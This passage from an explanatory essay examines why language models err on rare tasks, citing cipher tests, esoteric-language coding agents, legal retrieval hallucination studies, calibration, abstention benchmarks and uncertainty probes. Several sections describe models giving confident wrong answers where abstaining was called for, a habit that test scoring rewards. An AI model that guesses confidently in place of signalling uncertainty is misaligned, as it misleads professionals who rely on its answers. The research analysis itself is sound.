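The first factor on the right measures how well the question fits a given answer, and the second measures how common that answer is as a piece of text. When a question has a single right answer, the first factor should rule out all the others by being zero for them. But a model's estimates are imperfect, so several answers keep some probability, and the second factor can determine which one the model gives. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' behaviour should resemble this calculation, not that models carry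 it out.

Suppose what a model has learned about a question favours the right answer over a wrong one by 100 to 1, but the wrong answer is 1,000 times more common in ordinary text. The wrong answer is then 10 times more likely than the right one. If better training raised the 100 to 1 to 100,000 to 1, the right answer would be 100 times more likely. The bias towards common answers therefore causes the most errors where coverage is thin and the model has learned little about the question.

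The researchers tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models in 2023, with simple tasks such as decoding a shift cipher. The most common shift cipher replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the reader decodes the message by shifting each letter back. The procedure is the same whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

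GPT-4 also made more errors on other tasks when the correct answer was a less likely piece of text. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, and 53% when it was not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a counting test in which GPT-4 was 97% accurate when a list contained 30 letters and 17% accurate when it contained 29. The paper attributes the difference to people writing the number 30 more often.

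How common the task was also made a difference. Both models were much better at decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places than one that shifts them by 2. The shift of 13 is about 60 times more common on the internet because forum users hide puzzle solutions with it. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that a longer shift takes more steps to undo, so if difficulty alone mattered, the models should have done worse on the shift of 13.

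Errors of this kind can be hard to notice. When GPT-4 had to decode a message with the rare shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." The sentence is fluent because the model replaced an answer it could not work out with more common text. In legal work, the replacement would be a common rule, which is less likely to look odd than the wrong sentence in this example.

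These figures come from models that are long out of date, and the researchers asked for answers directly, without the step-by-step prompts already known to improve accuracy. They also said only that unlikely answers were harder for the models, not impossible.

The same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results, but the model was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

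The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed for o1-preview, which did about as well on the rare version as on the common one across five pairs of tasks. But most of its scores were close to perfect, which could have hidden a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When the words to be sorted all began with the letter "i", the model did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the other task, it decoded shift ciphers of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was likely, but it did worse on the shift of 12 when the message was less likely.

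The model scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second task. This suggests that extra reasoning can make up for a lack of practice as long as the task is easy enough.

Much stronger reasoning models have come out since September 2024, and it is unclear how much of either effect remains in them. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the bias could persist in any model trained to predict text, because the model's reasoning is also generated text. They suggest that running code might avoid it, since a program shifts letters the same way however likely the message is.

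In the standstill question, as in the cipher test, the usual answer is wrong. If the model doesn't read the unusual clause reliably, it is more likely to give the usual answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mentions the small example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Someone who gets this wrong has probably met a better-known version of the puzzle.

The software that picks each token can add to the problem. Badhe and colleagues note that common settings discard the least likely tokens before picking, to keep the text coherent. If the right name or number is among the discarded tokens, the model can't produce it.

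### Where rarity matters less

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models*, found no consistent link between a programming language's popularity and how well models write code in it. If errors depend on coverage, models should do better in popular languages. The researchers gave 14 models the same 267 tasks in six languages, classing PHP as low in popularity and Java as high. GPT-4o mini's code passed the tests on the first attempt 59% of the time in Python, 58% in PHP and 17% in Java.

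This is a good reason not to infer a model's accuracy from a language's popularity, but it is weak evidence against premise 1. All six languages are widely used, so even the least popular has plenty of public code. The rankings also measure how much people use a language, not how much of it is in the training data. Python came first for all 14 models on this measure, although Wang and colleagues adapted the tasks from a Python benchmark, which may have favored Python. Most of the models were also small or old. Languages with hardly any public code would be a better test.

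Rare wording is a separate problem from a rare subject. *Adam's Law* (2026) claims that models do better on a task when the user phrases it in more common words, and reports experiments in mathematics and translation. Its theorems cover only how well a model predicts the wording of the request, and the paper describes the step from predictable wording to better answers as a hypothesis. If the claim is right, the lawyer may get a better answer by asking in plain English, but rewording the request will not give the model the contents of the island's ordinance.

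White and Arase (2026) found in *FreqBLiMP* that rare words did surprisingly little harm to a model's grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "this book" and "these book", and checked whether a model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. They tested 67 kinds of contrast, first with common words and then with rarer ones. Words in the rarest group occur about once in every 6 million to 63 million words of text.

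The rare words made the sentences much less probable, but they hardly changed which sentence of a pair the models preferred. Across seven base models, accuracy was between 75.7% and 78.6% with common words and fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points with the rarest ones. The biggest drop was in a 31-billion-parameter model, so greater size did not reliably prevent the drop. A low input probability is therefore a poor sign that a model will get the task wrong.

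The losses were larger when the answer depended on a fact about a particular word. One test sentence uses "herself" to refer to a "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun, so it is correct only if that word refers to a woman. Others depend on whether a rare verb can take an object. When the contrast depended on a visible ending or on agreement between neighbouring words, rare vocabulary made little difference and sometimes improved the score. White and Arase conclude that the models apply general grammatical rules well to rare words but are weaker on facts about the words themselves.

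This division probably matters for the lawyer too. A model can learn from English material how to find the date when time starts to run, add the limitation period and allow for damage discovered late. It can then apply that method to the island. But it can't learn the length of the island's limitation period from English material.

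## How far scale, tools and feedback make up for poor coverage

Poor coverage may be a temporary problem. Larger models learn rarer tasks than smaller ones, and training models to reason before they answer seems to have narrowed the performance gap between common and rare tasks. A model that can search can look up the island's ordinance instead of relying on memory, and one that can run code can test its own work. If these abilities keep improving, the lawyer may soon get equally good answers about England and the island.

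The best evidence for this view comes from programming. In two 2026 papers, the research group Lossfunk gave models the same problems in programming languages that hardly anyone uses. In the first paper, the models failed nearly all of the problems. In the second, models had far more freedom to run and revise their code, and the best one solved nearly all of them.

### Easy problems in rare languages

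For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two integers to classic textbook algorithms. A program solves a problem only if it passes all six tests. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript.

The researchers then asked for the same programs in five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands and no variables. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. On GitHub, where programmers share code, about 685,000 projects are labeled Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace and 11 for Shakespeare.

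GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, got the best score in any of the five languages. It solved nine of the 80 problems (11.2%), all from the easiest 20, in Befunge-98, a language that lays out its commands on a grid. None of the five models solved any problems in Whitespace.

Every prompt included full documentation for the language, so missing information can't explain these scores. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. The researchers also ran each model's code in an interpreter, the software that runs a program, and showed the model the result. With up to five rounds of this feedback, GPT-5.4 went from solving two Brainfuck problems to solving five.

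GPT-5.4 failed in different ways in different languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, at least 70% of its programs had syntax errors and never ran. Apart from Befunge-98, these three languages have the fewest projects. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, many of its programs ran normally but gave the wrong output.

### What changed when agents could run their code

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same 80 problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. An agent could run its code any number of times and reuse files from earlier problems. It could then submit up to three programs per problem to tests whose inputs and expected outputs were hidden.

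The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved. "Xhigh" is a setting that lets GPT-5.4 reason at greater length. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's models, from largest to smallest.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
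| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 xhigh, so its improvement came from the tools and the way it could work, not from a bigger model or more training. This is strong evidence that a low score without tools is not a fixed limit.

The other agents could also run code, yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 still solved only 11.3%. A firm choosing an agent by ordinary tests would have found it hard to predict this weakness in an unfamiliar language. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real faults in Python projects, all six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6%, and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%.

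The strongest agents succeeded mainly by writing programs that generated code in the rare language. When Opus 4.6 had to add two integers in Brainfuck, it first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Brainfuck has no names for memory locations, so anyone writing it by hand has to remember what each location holds and where the program is pointing. In Python, the agent could name those locations, write each operation once and reuse it in later problems. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and nothing in the agents' instructions suggested it.

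To measure how much this mattered, the researchers banned the agents from writing programs to generate their code. On Brainfuck, Opus fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The ban also removed the agents' access to the command line, which may account for some of the drop. The choice of Python for the generators made little difference. GPT-5.4 still solved 77 problems using JavaScript and 79 using Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

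The agents therefore turned a poorly covered task into a well-covered one. They still depended on training coverage, but for Python, JavaScript or Rust instead of Brainfuck.

A written description of the method helped weaker agents little or not at all. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it, but 64 when it also had a small library of working Python functions. The library handled tasks such as arithmetic and printing numbers but contained no solutions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 problems to 8 with the description and 53 with the library added, while Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. Extra chances to run code also helped only some agents. Opus improved as the researchers raised the limit from three runs per problem to an unlimited number, but Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout.

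If this carries over to other work, telling an assistant to be careful with unusual requests will help less than giving it software that does the difficult steps. Newer models may need less of this help.

### Were the languages too rare or just too hard?

One objection to both studies is that they use languages designed to be difficult. A good Python programmer would also struggle to add two numbers in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra accept that the strange syntax matters even more than the shortage of training text.

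They reply that difficulty alone doesn't usually make leading models' performance collapse. Models have solved olympiad mathematics problems and some open research problems, and they write good code in Rust, which is less common than Python. But this only partly answers the objection, because olympiad problems are hard to solve, whereas adding two integers is easy to solve but hard to express in Brainfuck. We can't infer from models' success on olympiad problems how well they would write Brainfuck if it were common.

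The second study also suggests that difficulty matters. With tools, every agent did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has about 16 times as many GitHub projects. Without tools, models solved a few problems in Brainfuck and none in Whitespace. Rarity could explain the result without tools, but not why the order reversed with them.

The drop from 100% to 11.2% therefore combines the effects of rarity and difficulty, which these experiments can't separate. Sharma and Chopra say a proper test would vary the amount of an invented language in a model's training data. Huang and colleagues did something similar with artificial tasks and found that rarity alone was enough to prevent learning, though only in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

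It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the languages were to these models. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the languages are much rarer in public code than ordinary ones.

For the lawyer, the studies are more relevant to the standstill question than to the island question. The agents were given a description of the language and had to apply it, just as an assistant is given the unusual clause. The experiments did not require them to produce a fact they had never received.

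### Work that tests itself and work that doesn't

An interpreter runs a program in seconds and costs almost nothing to use. When the first version of Opus's adding program failed, the failure showed at once and the agent changed its approach. A lawyer's opinion on the island's limitation period gets no such test. If it is wrong, the lawyer may find out only when the defendant objects that the claim is too late, possibly years after the advice, and may never find out if the defendant doesn't notice.

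A doctor may see within an hour that a dose was too high, but a rare disease that the doctor missed can progress unnoticed for years. Some patients also recover despite a wrong diagnosis, which makes the diagnosis look right. The models that missed rare diseases in the study Badhe and colleagues describe couldn't have found their mistakes by trial and error, because no program checks whether a diagnosis is correct. A genetic test may show whether a patient has the disease, but someone has to suspect the disease before ordering the test.

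The value of feedback depends on how many wrong answers it lets through. Suppose an assistant gets a share e of its answers wrong, and an automatic check passes every right answer along with a share f of the wrong ones. Among the answers that pass,

error rate = e·f / (1 − e + e·f)

In the earlier example, 40% of the answers to poorly covered questions were wrong. If the check passes one in 20 of those wrong answers, about 3% of accepted answers will be wrong. If it passes four in five, about 35% will be. These figures are made up, but they show that products described as "checking their answers" can differ widely in how many errors they let through.

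Programming tests are often close to the first case, because a wrong program rarely gives the right output for several different inputs. Legal software can easily check that a cited statute exists, but this catches few errors other than invented statutes. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that for a claim to be reliable, the source must also support it and apply in the right place and on the right date. If an assistant cites the English Limitation Act for a legal claim on the island, the citation will pass the existence check, but the answer may still be wrong.

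An assistant that wrongly applies English law to the island is treating an unfamiliar problem as a familiar one, as the best coding agents did. The agents could try this safely because the interpreter rejected any result that didn't work, but the assistant has no comparable check.

An assistant also can't make up for missing feedback just by trying again. In one of Sharma and Chopra's tests, GPT-5.4 solved 5% of the Befunge-98 problems with one attempt each and 8.8% with eight. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 5% chance of success, eight attempts would have solved about 34%. The model tended to solve the same few problems and fail the others every time.

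Some professional tasks have good automatic checks. A program can recalculate the interest on a debt or count the days to a deadline, and an engineer can check a beam with structural-analysis software. But these checks cover only part of the work. The day count is no use if the limitation period is wrong, and the structural software tests the beam only against the loads the engineer entered.

### What retrieval does for legal answers

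In legal work, retrieval is the usual remedy for poor coverage, though it doesn't test the answer as an interpreter tests a program.

*Large Legal Fictions* found that public models without retrieval hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about American federal cases. Suppliers of legal research software then presented retrieval as the solution. A Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), tested this claim on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant suppliers in the United States. The researchers wrote 202 questions, and the products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them. The questions differed from those in the earlier study, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't measure how much retrieval helped.

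The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Suppliers sometimes used the word more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and its links led to real documents. But when the researchers asked its product for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that another judge had decided. The researchers suggest the search matched the word "judge" and a party called William Luther. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a reader has to open and understand the source to notice the error.

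The paper also explains that finding the right law is harder than finding similar text, because a passage may closely match the question but come from the wrong jurisdiction or decade. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may have seen far more training text about the general rule than about the exception, and so follow the general rule anyway. For example, it might apply the English rule even with the island's ordinance in its input. Poor coverage could therefore still cause errors after retrieval has supplied the missing law.

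These results are out of date, because LexisNexis released a second version of its product soon after the tests. But according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), hallucinations were still appearing in court filings by prominent law firms in April 2026. We can't work out the error rate from such cases, because nobody counts the filings in which the assistant was right.

More recent research does show that supplying the law helps. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked each reference to a statute or past case in models' written answers. About 15% of the statute references were hallucinations, compared with 67% of the case references. The models cited the law least often on criminal procedure, and 41% of those references were wrong, the highest rate of any subject. Giving the models the relevant statutes lowered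 the hallucination rate for every model tested.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, come closest to testing the island question with retrieval. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means adding search results to a model's input. They studied eight systems built by researchers, not commercial products, on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and on Luxembourg's civil code. Luxembourg has a small population, but its code descends from the French one, so models have probably learned a good deal of related law.

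The best system combined GPT-5 with an ordinary keyword search. On a standard set of questions, 20.1% of its answers about the GDPR contained an unsupported claim, compared with 8.3% of its answers about Luxembourg. On new questions that a legal expert wrote for the study, the rates were 22.5% for the GDPR and 33.8% for Luxembourg. Luxembourg had the lower rate only on the standard questions, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval removes the disadvantage of a small jurisdiction.

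There is also reason to be cautious about the 8.3% figure for answers with an unsupported claim. Das and colleagues separately found that 16.6% of the same answers had a claim that the evidence contradicts. By their definitions, every such answer should also count as having an unsupported claim. The first figure should therefore be at least as high as the second, and because it is lower, the two counts can't come from the same judgements.

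GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on some measures and worse on others. On the expert's questions, with a search that matches meaning instead of keywords, 4.2% of GPT-4's GDPR answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 18.3% of GPT-5's. Contradicted claims, which are more serious, fell from 18.3% to 12.7%. On Luxembourg's code, GPT-5 again had more answers with unsupported claims, while the rate of contradicted claims was the same for both models. GPT-5 also made more claims per answer, which gave it more chances to include an unsupported one.

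Some questions rest on a false assumption, such as one in the standard set that asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when it has no such requirement. The system with GPT-5 and keyword search made unsupported claims in 31% of its answers to the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR, compared with 16% for general research questions. The difference is uncertain because there were only 26 false-premise questions, but someone unfamiliar with an area of law is especially likely to ask one. If the lawyer asks how the English exception for late-discovered damage works on the island, and the island has no such exception, the search may return English material that seems to answer the question.

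## Whether the model's own confidence marks the weak answers

Even with retrieval, some answers are wrong, and the lawyer has no time to check them all with equal care. It would help if the assistant were visibly less confident about the island than about England. Premise 2 is that the model does not reliably mark its weak answers. Whether this holds depends on the model and on where we look for signs of low confidence.

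### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination, a separate property, is the tendency to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish weak answers from strong ones. In the made-up practice, the error rate is 2% on the 95 well-covered questions and 40% on the five poorly covered ones, so 96.1% of the answers are right overall. An assistant that attached "96.1% confident" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would not help the lawyer decide which answer to check because it would be the same for England and the island.

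Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The assistant that always gives 96.1% scores 0.5. An assistant that gave 98% on well-covered questions and 60% on the others would also be calibrated, and it would score about 0.74. Its confidence still wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group, but the lawyer would know which five questions to send to someone on the island.

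Calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If island work grows to 20 questions in 100, only 90.4% of the answers are right, so the assistant that states 96.1% confidence every time is now overconfident, even though only the mix has changed.

Post-training seems to damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Those charts show the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D. A sentence such as "I'm 90% sure" is generated text and need not match those probabilities.

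### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), argues that developers favour models that guess because they use such scores throughout development, from selecting data to choosing algorithms. Reinforcement learning should also favour guessing whenever the checking program gives zero for both an abstention and an error.

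Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and made many fewer errors, but a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first because its accuracy was slightly higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose to print the scoring rule in the question itself. The question sets a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

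p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. At the last of these, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model should abstain. If the lawyer thinks that a wrong limitation period does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold should be 0.99.

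Error penalties are an old idea, but test designers have usually applied them without telling the model, so it has no basis for deciding how cautious to be. When the question states the penalty rule, a good model can guess freely at a threshold of t = 0 and hold back at t = 0.9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this behavioural calibration. A tester can measure it by counting right and wrong answers at each threshold, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

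Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple way of reducing errors on SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. It kept the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The paper gives average scores with penalties of 0 and 1 for each wrong answer, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.

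| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. For GPT-5, it cut right answers by 7 percentage points and wrong answers by 30. But all four models score lower with the check when ranked by accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave it out.

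The check is also far from enough for the lawyer. A quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong, as were more than a third of those from Claude Opus 4.5. In those cases, the model had usually followed its wrong answer with a second one that it judged consistent with the first.

The models abstained more when the researchers stated a higher threshold in the question, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, and without the consistency check, all four models had average scores below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them.

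This experiment shows that the usual scoring penalises a useful safeguard. Because the experiment changed the models' instructions but not their training, it doesn't show how much more reliable a model would become if developers trained it against stated thresholds. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely give a threshold when they ask a real question. The lawyer could add one, though the results at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that these models would still have answered too often.

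### How often current models abstain

One large public test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalises errors. It has 6,000 questions, written with the help of an automated agent, on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer. The models get no search or other tools, and are told to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

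Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. The test reports

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. The website Live in the Future put the same model's hallucination rate at 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer fully correctly, so it answered about 37% of all the questions wrong. Partial answers and abstentions made up the other 6%. The model's index would be about 20.

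Even so, this is poor behaviour from a model told to abstain when unsure. When it could not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer six times out of seven instead of abstaining.

Scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on the original questions with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

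The leaders reach these scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, at 68%, but with an index of 46 it must be wrong on about 22% of the questions, roughly two-thirds of those it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, together with its index, implies that it gets about 59% right and under 5% wrong, and gives partial answers or abstains on the rest. It is therefore about as accurate as GPT-5.5 was, with roughly an eighth of the errors, on questions that are if anything harder.

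This is the best evidence against premise 2. At least one leading model, when told to, now withholds most of the answers it would get wrong, and a firm can choose its model on that basis. A firm that chose by accuracy alone would pick Fable 5.1 and get nearly five times as many wrong answers as with Gemini 4 Carbon.

The index also understates how much this choice matters in high-stakes work, because it sets the penalty for an error at 1. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.1's score would fall to about −130, while Gemini 4 Carbon would still score about 17. The comparison is slightly unfair to Fable 5.1, since nobody told the models that the penalty would be so high.

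A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%.

The test also doesn't show that models abstain on the poorly covered requests in a lawyer's work, because it measures only recall of isolated facts. A model that declines to name the island's ordinance may still give the usual answer to the standstill question, where the request contains every fact and the mistake is in the reasoning. A search that returns English material could also make the model less likely to abstain, because it then has something to base an answer on.

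### Measuring how much the answers vary

Asking the same question several times, as Curran and colleagues did, gives a second signal. If a model has learned the answer, it should mostly give the same answer each time, and if it is guessing, its answers should vary. Software can't just compare the words, because "six years" and "a period of 6 years from the date of damage" may be the same answer.

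Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for estimating uncertainty, sets out the procedure. The software collects several responses to a prompt. A separate model, trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, sorts them into clusters that mean the same thing. The software then calculates

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

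where pₖ is the share of responses in cluster k. If all ten responses give six years, H is 0. If six give six years, three give three years and one gives one year, H is about 0.9. Ten responses that all disagree give the maximum, about 2.3.

The library also offers spectral entropy, which uses degrees of similarity between responses instead of assigning each one to a single cluster.

Both measures reflect total uncertainty, so an ambiguous question raises them even if the model has learned every limitation period. A technique called input clarification is meant to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge.

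Low entropy is harder to interpret, because a model that was never trained on the island's ordinance may give the English period every time. H is then 0 even though the answer is wrong.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Some researchers look for the signal inside the model. They record its internal activity while it answers questions with known answers, then train a small program, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether an answer is right. This method needs only one answer per question, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier has and the lawyer does not.

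A probe also learns from training data, so the coverage problem applies to it too. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They scored each probe by discarding a model's answers, starting with those the probe rated least reliable, and tracking the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the probe ordered the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

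The table shows results on Llama 3.1 8B for one of the simplest probes, which was also among the most robust. It reads the middle of the network. The last row uses no probe, only the probability the model assigned to the text of its own answer.

| What the probe learned from | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
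| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, text probability only | 0.57 | −0.01 |

The probe beat the simple probability on familiar data, but the simple probability was better on unfamiliar data when the answers were short. With Llama, only one of the other methods beat the simple probability on unfamiliar short answers, and it did so by a small margin in the mildest shift. For long answers on unfamiliar data, which are mostly what the lawyer wants, no method was much better than chance.

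The size of the drop depends on how the answers are graded. When a language model judged whether they were right, the same probe's score on short answers fell from 0.68 to 0.45 between the first and last kinds of training data, a smaller drop than in the table. On long answers, it still fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

Stacey and colleagues found that the information is still present on unfamiliar data, since simple probes trained on each dataset separately worked well. The pattern of activity that goes with a right answer seems to change between datasets, so a probe trained on one relies on the wrong pattern in another. Like the trace that Nguyen and colleagues found, this signal is hard to use where nobody has collected answers to learn from.

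"Unfamiliar" here means unfamiliar to the probe. The test questions came from standard collections of trivia, science and news, which the language model's training may cover well. The simple probability scored 0.57 on every kind of shift only because it has no training data of its own to shift away from. This doesn't show that it would score as well on requests that the language model's training barely covers. The island question is probably unfamiliar to both the probe and the model, which makes it a harder case than any in the table.

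The choice of signal also mattered in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), which measured how much AUROC probes lost outside the domain they were trained in. Probes on the model's general internal activity lost 0.299, while probes on how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text lost 0.131. An untrained average of the attention measure did just as well in a new domain as a probe trained in a different one. The paper suggests that a wider spread goes with a less settled answer whatever the subject, so a probe has little to learn that would carry over to a new domain.

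Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *From Signals to Transfer*. They also warn that a probe's score on familiar data is not enough to measure progress, but they found that compressed, structured signals hold up better when the data changes. Their probes, trained on standard tests, still gave a useful signal when models wrote open-ended factual text, and were competitive with methods that sample several answers. They recommend starting with such probes and adapting them further to the domain where they will be used.

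One medical probe seems to be an exception. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports an AUROC close to 1 on the kinds of questions the probe was trained on and above 0.85 on a separate collection. But this probe detects whether a question is vague, not whether the answer is right. Vagueness is visible in the question, which may be why the probe also works on the separate collection. The lawyer's question about the island is clear, so a probe of this kind should not flag it.

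### A test on eight sports leagues

Anyone can ask a commercial assistant the same question five times. In 2026 an engineer interested in safety-critical uses published an informal test of whether doing so is enough to identify weak answers. The engineer asked Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast about eight sports leagues, from the American National Football League to the Finnish women's basketball league. The amount of online text about these leagues varies greatly.

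The main question was how many hours of play a league had in the season ending in 2023, including play-offs but not overtime. No website lists the figure, so a model has to find the number of teams and games and calculate the total. The engineer worked out the true values by hand. Each model had web search and answered five times in separate conversations. The engineer ran the whole procedure twice, which produced 320 answers, or 64 groups of five.

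The engineer also compared each model's stated confidence with its accuracy, defined as 1 minus the relative error, so that an answer 10% too high is 90% accurate. R² is 1 when the points on a chart lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when a line explains none of the variation. Across the 64 groups it was 0.02, so stated confidence was almost useless for predicting accuracy. One answer about the Finnish league was off by nearly 30%, although the model gave its confidence as 90%.

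Stability tracked accuracy much better, with an R² of 0.94. The engineer defined stability as 1 minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean.

Most of the remaining exceptions came from leagues that get little coverage. To filter them out, the engineer switched web search off and asked the models for the winning team's score in the final game of five different seasons. If a model declined to answer for a league, the engineer dropped that group, reasoning that the model had too little training data for its variation to be meaningful. With 52 groups left, R² rose to 0.995.

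That looks like a dependable gauge for anyone with a chat window, but much of the fit is arithmetic. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and the fifth is off by a fraction d of the true value. The average error is d/5. The standard deviation is

√[(4 × (d/5)² + (4d/5)²) / 4] = d/√5

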